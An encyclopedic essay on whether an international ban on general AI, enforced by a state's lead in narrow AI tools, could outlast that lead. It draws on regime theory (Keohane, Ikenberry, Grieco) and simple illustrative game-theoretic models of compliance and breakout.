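# Whether a Ban on General AI Could Outlast Its Enforcer's Technological Lead

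## A ban on general AI enforced by one state's superior narrow tools

A ban on general AI would be an international prohibition on building AI that can do most cognitive work, including AI research. No such ban exists as of December 2026. Supporters usually argue that because nobody yet knows how to control a system much more capable than its makers, nobody should build one until somebody does. A ban would need an enforcer, and some proposals give that role to a single state, or a small group of states, with a lead in narrow AI, such as programs that sift surveillance data, break into computer networks or help design weapons. The enforcer would use these tools to find and stop anyone in the world who tried to build general AI.

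The enforcer's lead in narrow tools would probably be temporary, because other states would build similar ones. The reasons for the ban would remain, but it is unclear what would then keep states from building general AI. States that expected the lead to end might comply only until the enforcer was too weak to stop them.

### What the ban would forbid and what it would leave legal

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) distinguishes narrow AI, which learns one task or a small set of tasks, such as recognising images or playing chess, and needs retraining to do anything else, from general-purpose systems, which handle a wide range of tasks, including many that their developers never trained them for. General-purpose systems range up to what Aguirre calls "full" AGI (artificial general intelligence), which performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts.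 The ban would start somewhat lower, at AI able to do most cognitive work, and would leave narrow tools legal. AI research is the most important part of that work, because a system that can do it can help build its own successor.

The line between general AI and narrow tools is blurry. Aguirre wants governments to bar AGI but keep what he calls tool AI, which may include general-purpose components of about average human ability, provided that people can reliably control the result. He would ban systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. These traits vary by degree, so a state that fully complies with the ban may still have systems close to the prohibited kind.

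The other term that recurs in this debate is decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in 2014 as technological and other superiority sufficient for complete world domination. Pivocajs, Leo and Pablo (2020) point out that such an advantage is relative, since a technology that would have allowed its owner to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) requires the holder to be able to sustain its position indefinitely, which Bostrom's definition does not. An advantage that lasts a year could therefore meet his definition but not the later one.

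### From Goertzel's nanny to Turchin's police

The plan descends from a rather different proposal by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. His *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011) proposed building a single, mildly superhuman general AI and connecting it to worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots. One of its fixed goals would be to prevent any technology that threatened its work. It would guard humanity while people worked out how to build something better, and it would have to cede control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. The journal version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), also allows for a nanny that holds off such an AI for ever. Goertzel had little faith in voluntary restraint. He thought that if the United States stopped developing AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology, China and Russia would most likely see an opportunity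 and carry on.

Alexey Turchin's *Narrow AI Nanny* (2018) is the fullest early statement of the version with narrow tools. Turchin kept the nanny's job and changed the machine. A superintelligent guardian, he argued, brings back all the control problems that it was supposed to postpone. So he gave the work to narrow AI in the hands of a nuclear power's intelligence service, most probably the US National Security Agency or its counterpart in the Chinese government. His plan has four steps:

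1. Gain a decisive advantage, and know that one has it.
2. Use it to take over the world.
3. Create a global surveillance system, the "AI police", that controls every possible source of global risk, including biological risks, nuclear weapons and unauthorised AI research.
4. Ban advanced AI research altogether, or advance it slowly along some safe path.

Turchin says the plan is "not what we recommend". He presents it as the most logical course for a hypothetical rational agent, and warns that it amounts to starting a war against the whole world without an overwhelming advantage. He would much prefer that all countries form a committee for the prevention of global risks through the United Nations, though he thinks this is unlikely and that the committee would also need AI police. He is less detached in his conclusion, where he writes that the narrow-AI approach "could be our only chance"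 to stop a hostile superintelligence.

The first step requires the state to know how far ahead it is, because a state that misjudges its margin may start a world war. Turchin recalls that the United States had nuclear superiority in the 1940s, but vague Soviet hints in 1947 that the atomic secret was no longer secret left the size of its margin uncertain. He therefore wants dominance in information first, and his model is the Allied codebreaking machine of the Second World War. The Allies could infer that they were ahead because the Axis powers never switched to harder codes, as they would have done if they had similar machines. Turchin does not discuss a difficulty that this example raises. The codebreakers' lead held while the other side was unaware of it, but a ban has to deter. Turchin himself expects that the enforcer may need to give a credible demonstration of its power to disarm rivals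 before they comply, and this would show them what they have to defend against.

Turchin writes that any decisive advantage from narrow AI will be temporary and may last no more than one year. He does not say what happens to the ban after that, though it could be needed for much longer. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue for an internationally agreed halt to frontier AI and think the research needed before development could safely resume might take decades.

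In theory, Goertzel's AI nanny would keep its lead for as long as it works, because it is smarter than any person and suppresses the technologies that could rival it. Turchin avoids the problem of controlling such a machine by relying on narrow tools that a government can control. But other governments can build those tools too, so the enforcer could lose its lead and the ban might not last.

Read charitably, the plan might have the enforcer use its year of superiority to install its police inside every capable research centre on Earth. That could close part of the gap, because running the system may take less superiority than imposing it did. But the enforcer would have to maintain the system inside countries that accepted it under threat, even as that threat faded.

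### Detecting, stopping and denying

The enforcer's technological lead lets it detect violations of the ban, stop them, and deny would-be violators the inputs they need. These abilities can fade at different speeds, so the lead is not a single quantity.

Detection is the job Turchin describes most fully. His AI police would look for signs of dangerous work and would have no blind spots. Barnett and Scher list more ordinary methods, including tracking data centres and chip production, recruiting spies, setting up a whistleblower programme, and noticing when well-known experts drop out of public view or stop publishing. Several of these methods need no great superiority in AI, but they do need something visible to look for. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, expect that more efficient algorithms, better hardware and training spread over many sites will at some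 point make big data centres unnecessary for progress beyond the current frontier. If they are right, detection will get harder even if no rival improves its own narrow tools.

To stop a violation, the enforcer must hack, sabotage or bomb the project, or convincingly threaten to. Its ability to do this declines as projects become better protected. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss a similar case, in which rival powers deter each other's AI projects by threatening sabotage. They suggest that state-backed projects could become so resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage that only missile strikes would remain as an option. An enforcer in that position might have to risk nuclear war to stop a violation.

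Denial enforces a ban by cutting off the supply of something AI development requires. *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) identifies chip factories as the scarcest requirement, since they cost billions of dollars each and there were about 200 worldwide at the time. Closing them would stop the production of new computers, but the paper acknowledges that the world may already have enough chips to build general AI. Export controls, a milder form of denial, also have weaknesses. Barnett and Scher mention smuggling and the possibility that controls push China into building its own chip industry.

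A tool that serves one of these jobs may be useless for another. Turchin notes that a program able in theory to win a nuclear war could not do police work, so its owner would have to invent something else quickly. The order in which the enforcer loses its abilities also matters. If it loses detection first, the ban may fail unnoticed while the enforcer still believes it is working. If it first loses the power to stop violations, every state can see the first violation go unpunished and judge for itself whether the ban still holds.

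### A lead that rivals may lawfully close

If a strong state bans others from having the weapon its strength depends on, their compliance preserves its lead. Compliance with a ban on general AI would not, because the enforcer's strength depends on narrow tools, which stay legal for everyone. A rival can openly develop better surveillance software, harden its networks, train engineers and build chip factories. It may match the enforcer before it first violates the ban, and until then the enforcer has no breach to punish.

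The enforcer gives up its best means of staying ahead. *Demonstrating Restraint* mentions compounding effects that could turn a small initial lead in powerful AI into a much larger one. Barnett and Scher examine a scenario that depends on such effects, in which a US national project runs AI systems as automated AI researchers, and they reject it as too dangerous. An enforcer that obeys its own ban cannot use automated researchers, so it has to stay ahead with human researchers and narrow tools, which its rivals also have.

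The enforcing state could exempt itself from the ban. Turchin's fourth step leaves room for this, since someone would have to do the slow, safe advancing. But the exemption would give that state a monopoly, and other states would have more reason to break the ban because they would face what *Demonstrating Restraint* calls trampling, the use of an AI-based advantage to undermine their survival. The exemption would also bring back the control problem. Turchin acknowledges that a world government that adopts more advanced AI faces this problem at a new level, while one that refuses it may fail to foresee new dangers.

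The enforcer could instead extend the ban to its rivals' narrow tools. That would slow the rivals down, but it would require far more policing and give them far more reason to resent the ban. It would also take away the medical, scientific and economic benefits that, Aguirre argues, let people do without AGI.

Secrecy is a less demanding remedy. Turchin argues that a secret agency can use everything that open researchers publish while sharing nothing in return, so it would always be ahead of public knowledge. That seems right for universities and companies that publish their work, but secrecy gives the enforcer no lead over another state's secret agency that reads the same papers.

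### Whether AI gives anyone a decisive advantage

Some analysts doubt that AI would let any state dominate the others, even one that raced ahead without a ban. Much of the doubt concerns nuclear weapons. A decisive advantage would have to reduce the expected harm from a retaliatory strike to a level the attacker could accept, and according to *Demonstrating Restraint* this would take "a battery of demanding technical conditions". An attacker might hope to find and destroy submarines and mobile missile launchers, or to build a missile defence that lets nothing through. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) reports the political scientist James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could defeat such schemes, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. Pimpale (2026), however, argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear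 Deterrence* that a large enough AI lead could let one nuclear power disarm another.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether a state's lead would be large enough to be decisive. They imagine AI progress as a ladder of capability levels. There may be no single decisive rung, so a state might have to reach rung 30 while its competitors were still on rung 15. Competitors could prevent this by stealing a leading model, training their own systems on its outputs, or sabotaging the leader's projects. AI companies cannot at present stop a determined state from stealing their models. The two philosophers do not consider any of this conclusive, because companies may improve their security, perhaps with the help of AI.

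These arguments mostly concern general AI or superintelligence. They should apply with more force to narrow tools, which are weaker, and Turchin partly concedes this. He says that most of what he describes gives only a "major strategic advantage", a term he takes from Kaj Sotala. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, defines it as enough advantage to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. Such an advantage is poorly suited to enforcing a ban, because a state can be able to do catastrophic harm to its rivals and still be unable to see into their laboratories. Turchin adds that the smaller the advantage, the riskier and more violent its use.

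On the other hand, enforcing a ban may take much less power than dominating the world. The enforcer only has to prevent one kind of project, which for now needs rare chips and many specialists. Barnett and Scher suggest that aiming at one specific strategic capability may be much safer than building superintelligence and hoping that something decisive comes of it. Nobody has shown whether any set of narrow tools would be enough.

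### Three questions about durability

A fading lead is a problem only if narrow tools are enough to enforce the ban at the start. If they are, the ban's later survival depends on the answers to three questions. No such ban has ever existed, so the evidence on each question has to come from theory, from other prohibitions and institutions, or from measurements of AI progress without a ban.

1. *Does the lead shrink?* Turchin's single year is a guess, with no calculation behind it. Rivals may catch up at different rates in chips, in models and in methods, and a ban would itself alter those rates.
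2. *Does compliance depend on the lead?* It does if fear of the enforcer is the only thing that restrains states. They might also comply because they fear general AI themselves, or because each prefers restraint as long as the others show it, which is what a proposed treaty between the United States and China would have to rely on. The political scientist Robert Keohane argued that international institutions can outlive the dominant power that set them up.
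3. *Does the expectation of shrinkage undo compliance early?* A ban might fail well before the enforcer is actually weak, because governments plan ahead.

A state that expects the enforcer to be much weaker in five years has reason to obey the ban today, because it would probably be caught breaking it. It also has reason to spend those years on lawful preparation, such as acquiring chips, training engineers and building hardened sites. From outside, this looks the same as sincere compliance. But each year of preparation shortens the time the state would need for a breakout, meaning an open or secret rush to build general AI. The enforcer can see this too, and may strike while it still has the advantage.

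## Regime theory: why institutions can survive the decline of the state that built them

Political scientists and economists have argued since the 1970s about whether international rules can outlast the power of the state that made them. Their main example was the economic order the United States built after the Second World War, because American power seemed to be declining while many of the rules still held. A ban on general AI would differ in important ways from rules about tariffs and exchange rates, so their conclusions apply to it only by analogy. But these scholars worked out in detail why a government might keep obeying a rule after the enforcer had lost much of its power to punish.

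### Hegemonic stability theory

According to hegemonic stability theory, the world economy stays orderly only while one dominant state, the hegemon, makes and enforces the rules. *A Really Big Question* (Cohen, 2008) traces the idea to the economist Charles Kindleberger, who published a history of the Great Depression in 1973. Kindleberger thought the Depression was so long and deep because Britain could no longer stabilise the world economy and the United States was not yet willing to. A stabiliser had to keep its market open to imports, lend abroad during downturns and supply emergency cash in a crisis. Kindleberger concluded that "there has to be a stabilizer, one stabilizer", because every country benefits from stability whether or not it contributes, so most will leave the job to someone else.

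In the political scientist Robert Gilpin's version of the theory, the dominant state writes rules that serve its own interests, and the order lasts until a serious challenger appears. As power shifts, rising states try to change those rules, and they keep trying for as long as they expect the gains to outweigh the effort.

Kindleberger's theory implies that nobody will take over policing the ban once the enforcer stops. If Gilpin was right, a rival may also become strong enough to rewrite the ban in its own favour, perhaps by allowing itself to build general AI.

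The historical record fits the theory only loosely. Stephen Krasner compared the openness of world trade in six periods between 1820 and the 1970s, and Cohen reports that the leading state's power explained only three of them. Barry Eichengreen's *Hegemonic Stability Theories of the International Monetary System* covers the gold standard, the interwar years, and the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates after the Second World War. He looked separately at how each arrangement began, ran and fell apart. The evidence was mixed, and a hegemon seemed neither necessary nor sufficient.

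### Harmony, cooperation and regimes

In *After Hegemony*, Keohane (1984) set out to explain what could take the hegemon's place. He granted the pessimists' assumption that governments are rational and selfish, but tried to show that their conclusion did not follow.

He began by distinguishing cooperation from harmony. States are in harmony when each one's policy, chosen without regard for the others, happens to help them, so nobody needs to adjust. States cooperate when they change policies that would otherwise clash, through bargaining or tacitly, until each government sees the others' policies as helping it towards its own goals. Cooperation therefore starts from conflict, and it can involve threats and punishments as well as promises.

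If every government believed that general AI would destroy its own country no matter who built it, they would be close to harmony, and the ban would mostly have to restrain companies and private groups. The case is harder when governments fear general AI in a rival's hands but would like to have it themselves, because two such governments may race to build it despite their shared fear.

States manage conflicts of this kind through regimes, which are "principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures around which actors' expectations converge" in one area of international relations. Keohane took this definition from a conference volume that Krasner edited in 1983. The table compares Keohane's monetary example with a hypothetical ban.

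| Part of a regime | What it contains | Postwar monetary regime | A ban on general AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles | Beliefs and shared purposes | Trade and payments should become freer | General AI is too dangerous to build for now |
| Norms | General rights and duties | No state manipulates its exchange rate for national advantage | No state builds general AI or helps another to |
| Rules | Specific instructions | Pegged exchange rates, 1958 to 1971 | A limit on training compute |
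| Procedures | Ways to apply and change the rules | Consultation when a rate had to change | A council that can lower the limit |

A regime's norms can outlast its rules. Governments abandoned pegged exchange rates in the early 1970s but still accepted the norm against manipulating rates, though Keohane thought the norm probably worked less well afterwards. A ban on general AI would need the same flexibility, because algorithmic progress lowers the training compute needed for a given capability. Any fixed compute limit would eventually be too high, and members would have to keep agreeing on lower ones.

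### What regimes do for selfish governments

Under conditions the economist Ronald Coase described, governments would not need institutions to reach agreements that benefit them all. Suppose soot from a paint factory dirties a laundry's washing. The laundry could dry its washing indoors for $20,000, or the factory could stop the soot for $10,000. Even if the law lets the factory pollute, the laundry can pay it, say, $15,000 to stop, and both come out ahead.

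Coase's result depends on clear legal rights, perfect information and costless bargaining. Keohane pointed out that world politics has none of these, so governments miss agreements that would benefit them all. He compared them to people trading used cars. Buyers cannot tell a good car from a bad one, so they offer a low price, and the owners of good cars don't sell. Similarly, a government that cannot tell whether its partner will keep a promise will offer less in return, or refuse the deal.

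Keohane thought information was the most valuable thing a regime provides. A regime sets standards by which members can judge one another, and it may have a secretariat that gives them all the same facts. Officials who meet regularly also learn what their counterparts are likely to do. Governments that leak have an unexpected advantage because outsiders can check their sincerity, while secretive governments have severe difficulty proving theirs. Keohane cited a Cold War example from the strategist Thomas Schelling, who wrote in 1960 that if the Soviets suspected an American surprise attack when none was coming, telling them the truth would not be enough. The United States would need some way to authenticate the facts. A state that wanted to prove it was not building general AI would face the same problem.

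Regimes also make bargaining easier. Once members have a forum and agreed principles, they do not have to renegotiate everything whenever a new problem comes up. A ban would constantly raise new questions, such as whether a new system was still a narrow tool.

Regimes also link issues. Keohane imagined a government whose manufacturers want protection from foreign nuts and bolts. Import quotas would serve its interests if nothing else were at stake, but the government also wants other countries to open their markets to its semiconductors, and breaking the trade rules would put that at risk. He called considering only the first issue "myopic self-interest". A government that looks further ahead may obey a rule that hurts its interests on one issue to protect its interests on another.

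Punishment plays a small part in his account. The postwar trade agreement, the GATT, let members retaliate against rule-breakers, but by the early 1980s they had used the provision only once, without much effect. Retaliation hurts the country that carries it out, while everyone shares the benefit. Fear of setting a bad precedent is also a weak deterrent, because most of the damage falls on others. A bad reputation, however, hurts the violator itself, because future partners will be warier and offer worse terms. This gives even a selfish government a reason to keep its word, as long as it expects to need more agreements later.

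### Why keeping a regime is easier than creating one

Regimes are hard to build because governments must first overcome the mistrust and difficulty of bargaining that regimes help reduce. Once a regime exists, it supplies some of the information and contacts it needs to keep going. Members who dislike parts of it may still prefer keeping it to the trouble of starting again. Keohane remarked that if regimes took no effort to build, there would be little point in having them, since governments could make a new agreement whenever they needed one.

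He supported this with the economist Oliver Williamson's model of business cartels. Cartel members can settle into high or low cooperation, and either tends to persist. Moving them from low to high cooperation takes much better conditions than keeping them there. This is probably the most important idea in regime theory for the ban. The enforcer's lead might create the conditions states need to reach high cooperation. When the lead shrinks, conditions worsen, but the ban survives as long as they remain good enough to sustain that cooperation.

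Nobody knows where the lower threshold would lie for general AI, and it could be so high that the ban fails after a modest loss of enforcing power. The model also assumes that members have had time to establish communication and a record of cooperation. Keohane expected a long lag between American decline and the decay of the postwar regimes because their networks of officials were unusually dense. If Turchin's guess of a one-year advantage is right, an enforcer would have very little time to build similar networks.

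### The evidence from trade, money and oil

Keohane's most encouraging evidence comes from trade. Governments became more protectionist in the 1970s, especially over textiles and steel, yet the industrialised countries' exports fell in volume only in the recessions of 1975 and 1982–83. In all other years, exports grew faster than the countries' economies. Even protectionist governments showed some respect for the rules. The United States often negotiated "voluntary" limits with exporting countries, which got round the GATT without openly breaking it, although import quotas would have been simpler and brought in more money. A state under a ban could likewise keep to the letter of a compute limit while improving its algorithms.

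In monetary affairs, the hegemon itself broke the rules. The United States had accepted limits on its freedom of action under Bretton Woods for some years, but on 15 August 1971 it ended the arrangement unilaterally. The institutions and some of the norms survived, but the central rules did not. An enforcer that saw its lead in narrow tools disappearing would also have a motive to break the ban, since general AI might restore its position, although discussions of a declining enforcer usually treat its rivals as the danger.

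The oil regime collapsed. Before 1939 a handful of international companies had divided up production and markets, and their understanding not to compete on price lasted into the postwar years. Governments in the producing countries then became more assertive, and new companies entered the market. By the late 1960s Keohane could find no rules that all the influential players accepted. Of his three cases, this one most resembles the enforcer's problem, because the regime rested on a few firms' control of a scarce resource and ended when others got hold of it. Consumer countries later responded to the oil embargo of the 1970s by creating the International Energy Agency (IEA), whose members promised to share oil in an emergency. Keohane cited it as a regime that states built without a hegemon's active effort.

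These cases test his argument only if American power had declined, which is doubtful. Cohen reports that the American share of world output fell from a third in 1950 to less than a quarter 25 years later. But much of the fall came from other countries' recovery after the war, and it had more or less levelled off by the end of the 1980s. Susan Strange, who had called America's lost hegemony a myth, said that a book titled *After Hegemony* ought to be about the distant future. Keohane conceded the point in 2000. In *Influence and Hegemony* (2017), Reich and Lebow take the opposite view, that American hegemony was brief if it ever existed. If they are right, the postwar institutions lasted for decades without a hegemon, but if Strange was right, those institutions have never had to survive without one.

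In *After Hegemony Cooperation is Still Possible*, Keohane (2016) recalled arguing, in an article that previewed the book, that cooperation could persist even though the United States had lost its hegemony, meaning its ability to make and enforce the rules. He had been answering people who expected a new era of conflict. His claim that cooperation is possible is much weaker than a forecast that any particular regime will last.

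By 2012, Keohane had become more insistent on leadership. In his review essay *Hegemony and After*, he wrote that without leadership each state tries to shift burdens onto others. He thought leaders do best by working through institutions, but that their burdens tend to grow because other states shirk. Voters in a democracy also lose interest in paying for leadership when they see no immediate threat. A successful ban could therefore lose public support. If nobody comes close to building general AI for ten years, the enforcer's public may wonder what it is paying for, and enforcement could weaken while the technological lead is still intact.

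A lead in narrow tools would be a limited form of hegemony. Colgan argues in *Partial Hegemony* (2020) that theories about states that dominate the whole system do not easily apply to states that dominate only part of it. The United States after 1945 could offer its partners military protection, loans and a huge market. An enforcer whose lead was in surveillance software might have much less to offer.

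### Replacing the hegemon with a small group

Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, attacked the assumption that only a single state can provide order. He argued that the theory holds only if order is a public good, which benefits contributors and non-contributors alike, and if states cannot act collectively. He used simple formal models to show that a hegemon's decline can make the total outcome for states better and its division fairer. Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, thought his defence of this claim was ill-founded but offered a different model that supported the same basic conclusion.

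A made-up example shows how a group of states could police the ban without a dominant state. Suppose that helping costs a state 10 units a year, and that each state's help is worth 4 units to every state. A state that helps alone loses 6 units. If two help, each loses 2, but if three help, each gains 2. None of the three would act alone, yet each has reason to continue if it expects the others to quit when it does. Schelling used the term "k-group" for a group just large enough for its members to gain by helping together.

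Such a group needs some way to coordinate. *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony* argues that the great powers together may have a hegemon's resources but still face mistrust, poor information and the temptation to cheat unless an institution organises them.

Few states could build general AI soon, which favours a group of this kind. But in the example every contribution adds something, whereas a ban that holds in three countries may be worthless if a fourth builds one. The group would have to include every state able to build general AI, or be strong enough to stop those outside it. Both would become harder as chips and knowledge spread.

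### Restraint while the enforcer is still strong

Ikenberry (2000), in *After Victory*, studied what leading states did with their power after major wars, particularly in 1815, 1919 and 1945. The winner can dominate other states, abandon them, or try to turn its temporary advantage into an order they accept. They will accept it only if the winner calms their fears of being dominated or abandoned. One way to do this is what he calls strategic restraint, in which the leader joins institutions that limit its own use of power and weaker states commit in return to rules it likes. The leader gives up some gains now for rules that may still favour it when it is weaker.

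He asks why weaker states would tie themselves down now if they expect the hegemon to decline and could get better terms later. Part of his answer is that they most want limits on the strong state when the gap in power is widest, because that is when they are most exposed. An enforcer that wanted a lasting ban would therefore do best to bargain at the height of its lead. It might submit its own laboratories to inspection and accept limits on its use of cyber and surveillance tools.

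Ikenberry thinks such institutions are much of the reason relations among the United States, Western Europe and Japan stayed stable after the Soviet threat had gone. He also thinks they reassured the Soviet Union, whose leaders accepted a united Germany inside NATO partly because Western institutions made the West less likely to exploit Soviet weakness. That example is encouraging for a ban, since the enforcer's rivals would be the states that most need reassurance.

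Ikenberry expects binding institutions to hold better among democracies, but a ban would have to include China. The strong state's restraint may also fail to last. *Reflections on After victory* (Ikenberry 2019) revisits his argument in light of the American invasion of Iraq and the rise of China. The invasion makes it hard to believe that institutions will always hold back a state with a large military advantage. A ban's enforcer would also be promising to restrain its use of hacking tools that nobody else can see.

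### Three objections

Joseph Grieco argued in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988) that states worry about how much their partners gain as well as about their own gains, because today's partner may be tomorrow's enemy. He wrote a state's utility as

*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*),

where *V* is its own payoff, *W* is its partner's, and *k* measures how much it minds a gap. If an agreement brings a state 10 units and its partner 14, a state with *k* = 1 values it at 6 and signs. With *k* = 3 the value is −2 and it refuses a deal that would have made it better off. John Mearsheimer pressed a related case in *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994). He held that institutions mostly reflect the distribution of power and have little influence of their own, so they should change when power does.

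Keohane accepted that governments may resist a beneficial agreement if it helps others more, and that the most powerful members largely shape a regime. But he replied to the realists that institutions still change what governments know and expect, and therefore what they think is in their interest. Snidal later added that concern about relative gains hinders cooperation most when only two states matter, and less as the number grows. This offers little reassurance if the ban depends mainly on the United States and China. However, the same concern can also favour a ban, because a government that cares intensely about its relative position has a lot to lose from a race to general AI, and may prefer to avoid one if it is unsure of winning.

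Robert Jervis, in *Security Regimes* (1982), and Charles Lipson, in *International Cooperation in Economic and Security Affairs* (1984), explained why cooperation is harder in military matters than in trade. A country whose partner breaks a tariff agreement loses some money and can respond next year, but one whose partner secretly arms may not get another chance. Governments also find it harder to see what rivals are doing militarily, and weapons acquired for defence can look like preparation for attack. Keohane relied on the opposite conditions, noting that governments can usually reverse a decision to cooperate when they find a partner cheating, and that economic relations are safer because a sudden act of violence is unlikely to end them.

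General AI looks like a security problem in this sense, and an extreme one if the first state to build it could disarm the rest. The usual remedy is early warning. If a breakout takes two years and inspectors would notice within six months, the other members have at least eighteen months to respond, so one act of cheating need not be fatal. States have made regimes work on this basis, including the nuclear nonproliferation regime. But algorithmic progress and stockpiled chips would shorten the breakout time, so members could lose the time to respond that made cooperation safe at the start.

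The third objection is that a high rate of compliance may not show that agreements change what states do. Keohane quoted the lawyer Louis Henkin's view that almost all nations keep almost all of their obligations almost all of the time. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom measured the depth of an agreement by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They argued that many treaties are shallow, and that states comply with them because they require little. Deeper agreements give members more to gain by cheating, so they need stronger punishment.

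A ban on general AI would be very deep for any country close to building it. It would also get deeper with time, since the temptation to break it would grow as general AI became cheaper to build. The ban would then need more enforcement just as the enforcer was losing its lead. Downs and his colleagues did not show that deep agreements are impossible, and a group of states could in principle punish violators. But the good compliance record of ordinary treaties is weak evidence that the group would do so.

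### How well a ban meets Keohane's conditions

In Keohane's theory, institutions help states act on shared or complementary interests that they already have. Whether governments share an interest in banning general AI depends on what they believe about it. If they expect it to escape human control, each has reason to want the ban whatever happens to the enforcer. If they think the first state to build it could use it safely, each stands to gain by cheating successfully. These beliefs can change quickly. A serious accident might convince governments that they need the ban, as the oil crisis convinced oil importers that they needed the IEA, while years of safe and profitable narrow AI might persuade governments that the danger was exaggerated.

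The members would deal with each other constantly over inspections, chip sales and disputes about borderline systems. But retaliation and reputation matter only to a government that expects to need its partners again. A state that believed general AI would free it from that need could ignore both.

Institutions could contribute most by making members' conduct visible. At first the enforcer might find violations with its own superior surveillance. If it used its lead to get inspectors into data centres and chip factories everywhere, detection could come to depend on access rights that all members held, which would remain after rivals matched its software. Keohane cites the legal scholar Philip Heymann's observation that reputation restrains governments only when their actions are not secret and others can still retaliate. Spreading training over small sites would make violations easier to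 hide, and a successful breakout might leave others unable to retaliate.

Membership also has to bring benefits, but the main benefit of a ban, safety from other countries' general AI, goes equally to countries that refuse to join. Keohane noted that successful regimes often add something they can withhold. Only IEA members have a right to shared oil, only members of the International Monetary Fund can borrow from it, and countries that reject the trade rules can lose favourable tariffs. A ban could offer access to advanced chips or to narrow tools for medicine and science. Sharing the best tools would make membership more attractive, but it would also close the technological gap on which enforcement depends. If the enforcer keeps those tools to itself, members will have less reason to stay once they can make their own.

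### A ban that states accept and a ban forced on them

Keohane knew that strong states often push weaker ones into regimes. During and after the Second World War, the United States controlled the level of Britain's financial reserves and increased its control over Middle Eastern oil, which made it harder for Britain to resist American plans for trade and money. Some of the British who agreed to the terms thought them regrettable but necessary. Keohane's theory can still describe such a choice as rational, because a government joins when it expects to be better off inside the regime than outside, even if the hegemon has deliberately made staying outside worse.

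A government under the ban might weigh three reasons to comply against the expected gain from building general AI. If it cheated, it would lose the other members' restraint, it would lose the benefits of membership, and the enforcer might punish it. Only the last reason depends directly on the enforcer's lead. The ban can survive the loss of that lead if the first two reasons outweigh the gain by themselves. If governments comply mostly because they fear punishment, regime theory gives no reason to expect the ban to survive, however many inspectors and committees it has.

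Turchin's plan, with its world takeover and AI police, would produce a ban of the second kind, though it could perhaps turn into the first. Postwar Britain came to benefit from the order it had joined reluctantly, and governments that lived under a ban for some years might likewise start to value the safety and the access to technology. They would also have to believe that the enforcer was keeping to the ban, which is hard to establish when the enforcer has the best tools for hiding violations. A government that intended to wait for the enforcer's lead to end would have good reason to attend the meetings, accept the benefits and quietly argue for smaller inspection budgets.

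## Formal models: when expected decline makes states wait for a ban to fail

A government that wants to build general AI despite a ban can try now, wait until the enforcer is weaker, or give up. Game theorists model such choices by assigning a value to each option and working out which one a rational government would take. These models can show whether a government that foresees the enforcer's decline has any reason to break the ban before that decline. They cannot predict when a ban on general AI would fail, because nobody knows the true values.

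### A ban that rests only on fear

Suppose a rival gains 10 units from a successful breakout, loses 40 if the enforcer stops it, and gets 0 if it complies. All the numbers in this example are illustrative. If the enforcer stops a breakout with probability *q*, the rival complies as long as its expected loss is at least as large as its expected gain:

40*q* ≥ 10(1 − *q*), which means *q* ≥ 0.2.

The enforcer can miss four breakouts in five and still deter, because the penalty is four times the prize. If the penalty were 10, the same as the prize, the enforcer would have to stop half of them.

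Now let *q* start at 0.8 and fall by a quarter each year as the rival catches up.

| Year | Chance that the enforcer stops a breakout | Expected value of a breakout to the rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | −30.0 |
| 1 | 0.60 | −20.0 |
| 2 | 0.45 | −12.5 |
| 3 | 0.34 | −6.9 |
| 4 | 0.25 | −2.7 |
| 5 | 0.19 | +0.5 |

Coercion fails in year five. A rival that foresees this still does best to wait rather than defect sooner, because a breakout in year two would lose it 12.5 units on average, whatever it expects to happen later.

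The rival may even wait past year five, because its odds keep improving. A breakout is worth 2.9 in year six and 7.0 in year nine. If the rival values a unit next year at 0.9 of a unit today, and nobody else builds general AI first, year nine is the best time to try.

Competition with other states shortens the rival's wait. In year four, the rival knows that the enforcer will soon be unable to deter those states either. Suppose that complying for another year carries an even chance of falling behind one of them, which has a payoff of −10. Compliance is then worth −5 instead of 0, and the rival complies only if *q* is at least 0.3. In year four *q* is about 0.25, so the ban fails a year earlier than it would without competition.

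### Reciprocity and backward induction

States might also comply because others do. Suppose two states decide each year whether to comply with the ban or cheat in some small way, such as training a model slightly above the compute limit. If both comply, each gets 3, and if both cheat, each gets 1. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which cheating is the better choice in any single year.

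Repetition changes the calculation. If each state will stop cooperating for good once the other cheats, a cheater gets 5 once and then 1 a year, while a state that holds back gets 3 every year. Let δ, the discount factor, be today's value of one unit next year. Holding back is worthwhile if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), which means δ ≥ 0.5.

Only a very short-sighted government would fail this test, and the damage to its reputation, which Keohane stressed, would make cheating even less attractive. None of these payoffs depends on the enforcer's lead. Reciprocity could therefore sustain the ban from year five, despite the enforcer's expected decline.

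Reciprocity is harder to sustain if it has a known end. Suppose everyone knows that cooperation will be impossible from year ten, because by then nobody will be able to detect violations. In year nine, a state gains nothing by complying, since its partner will cheat the next year anyway. Both therefore cheat in year nine, which removes the reason to comply in year eight, and so on back to the first year. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction.

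In the worked example, cooperation unravels back only to year five, because until then the enforcer can deter the rival without anyone's cooperation. If cooperation is impossible from that year onwards, the ban lasts as long as coercion does. Expected decline can therefore cancel only the years that reciprocity would have added.

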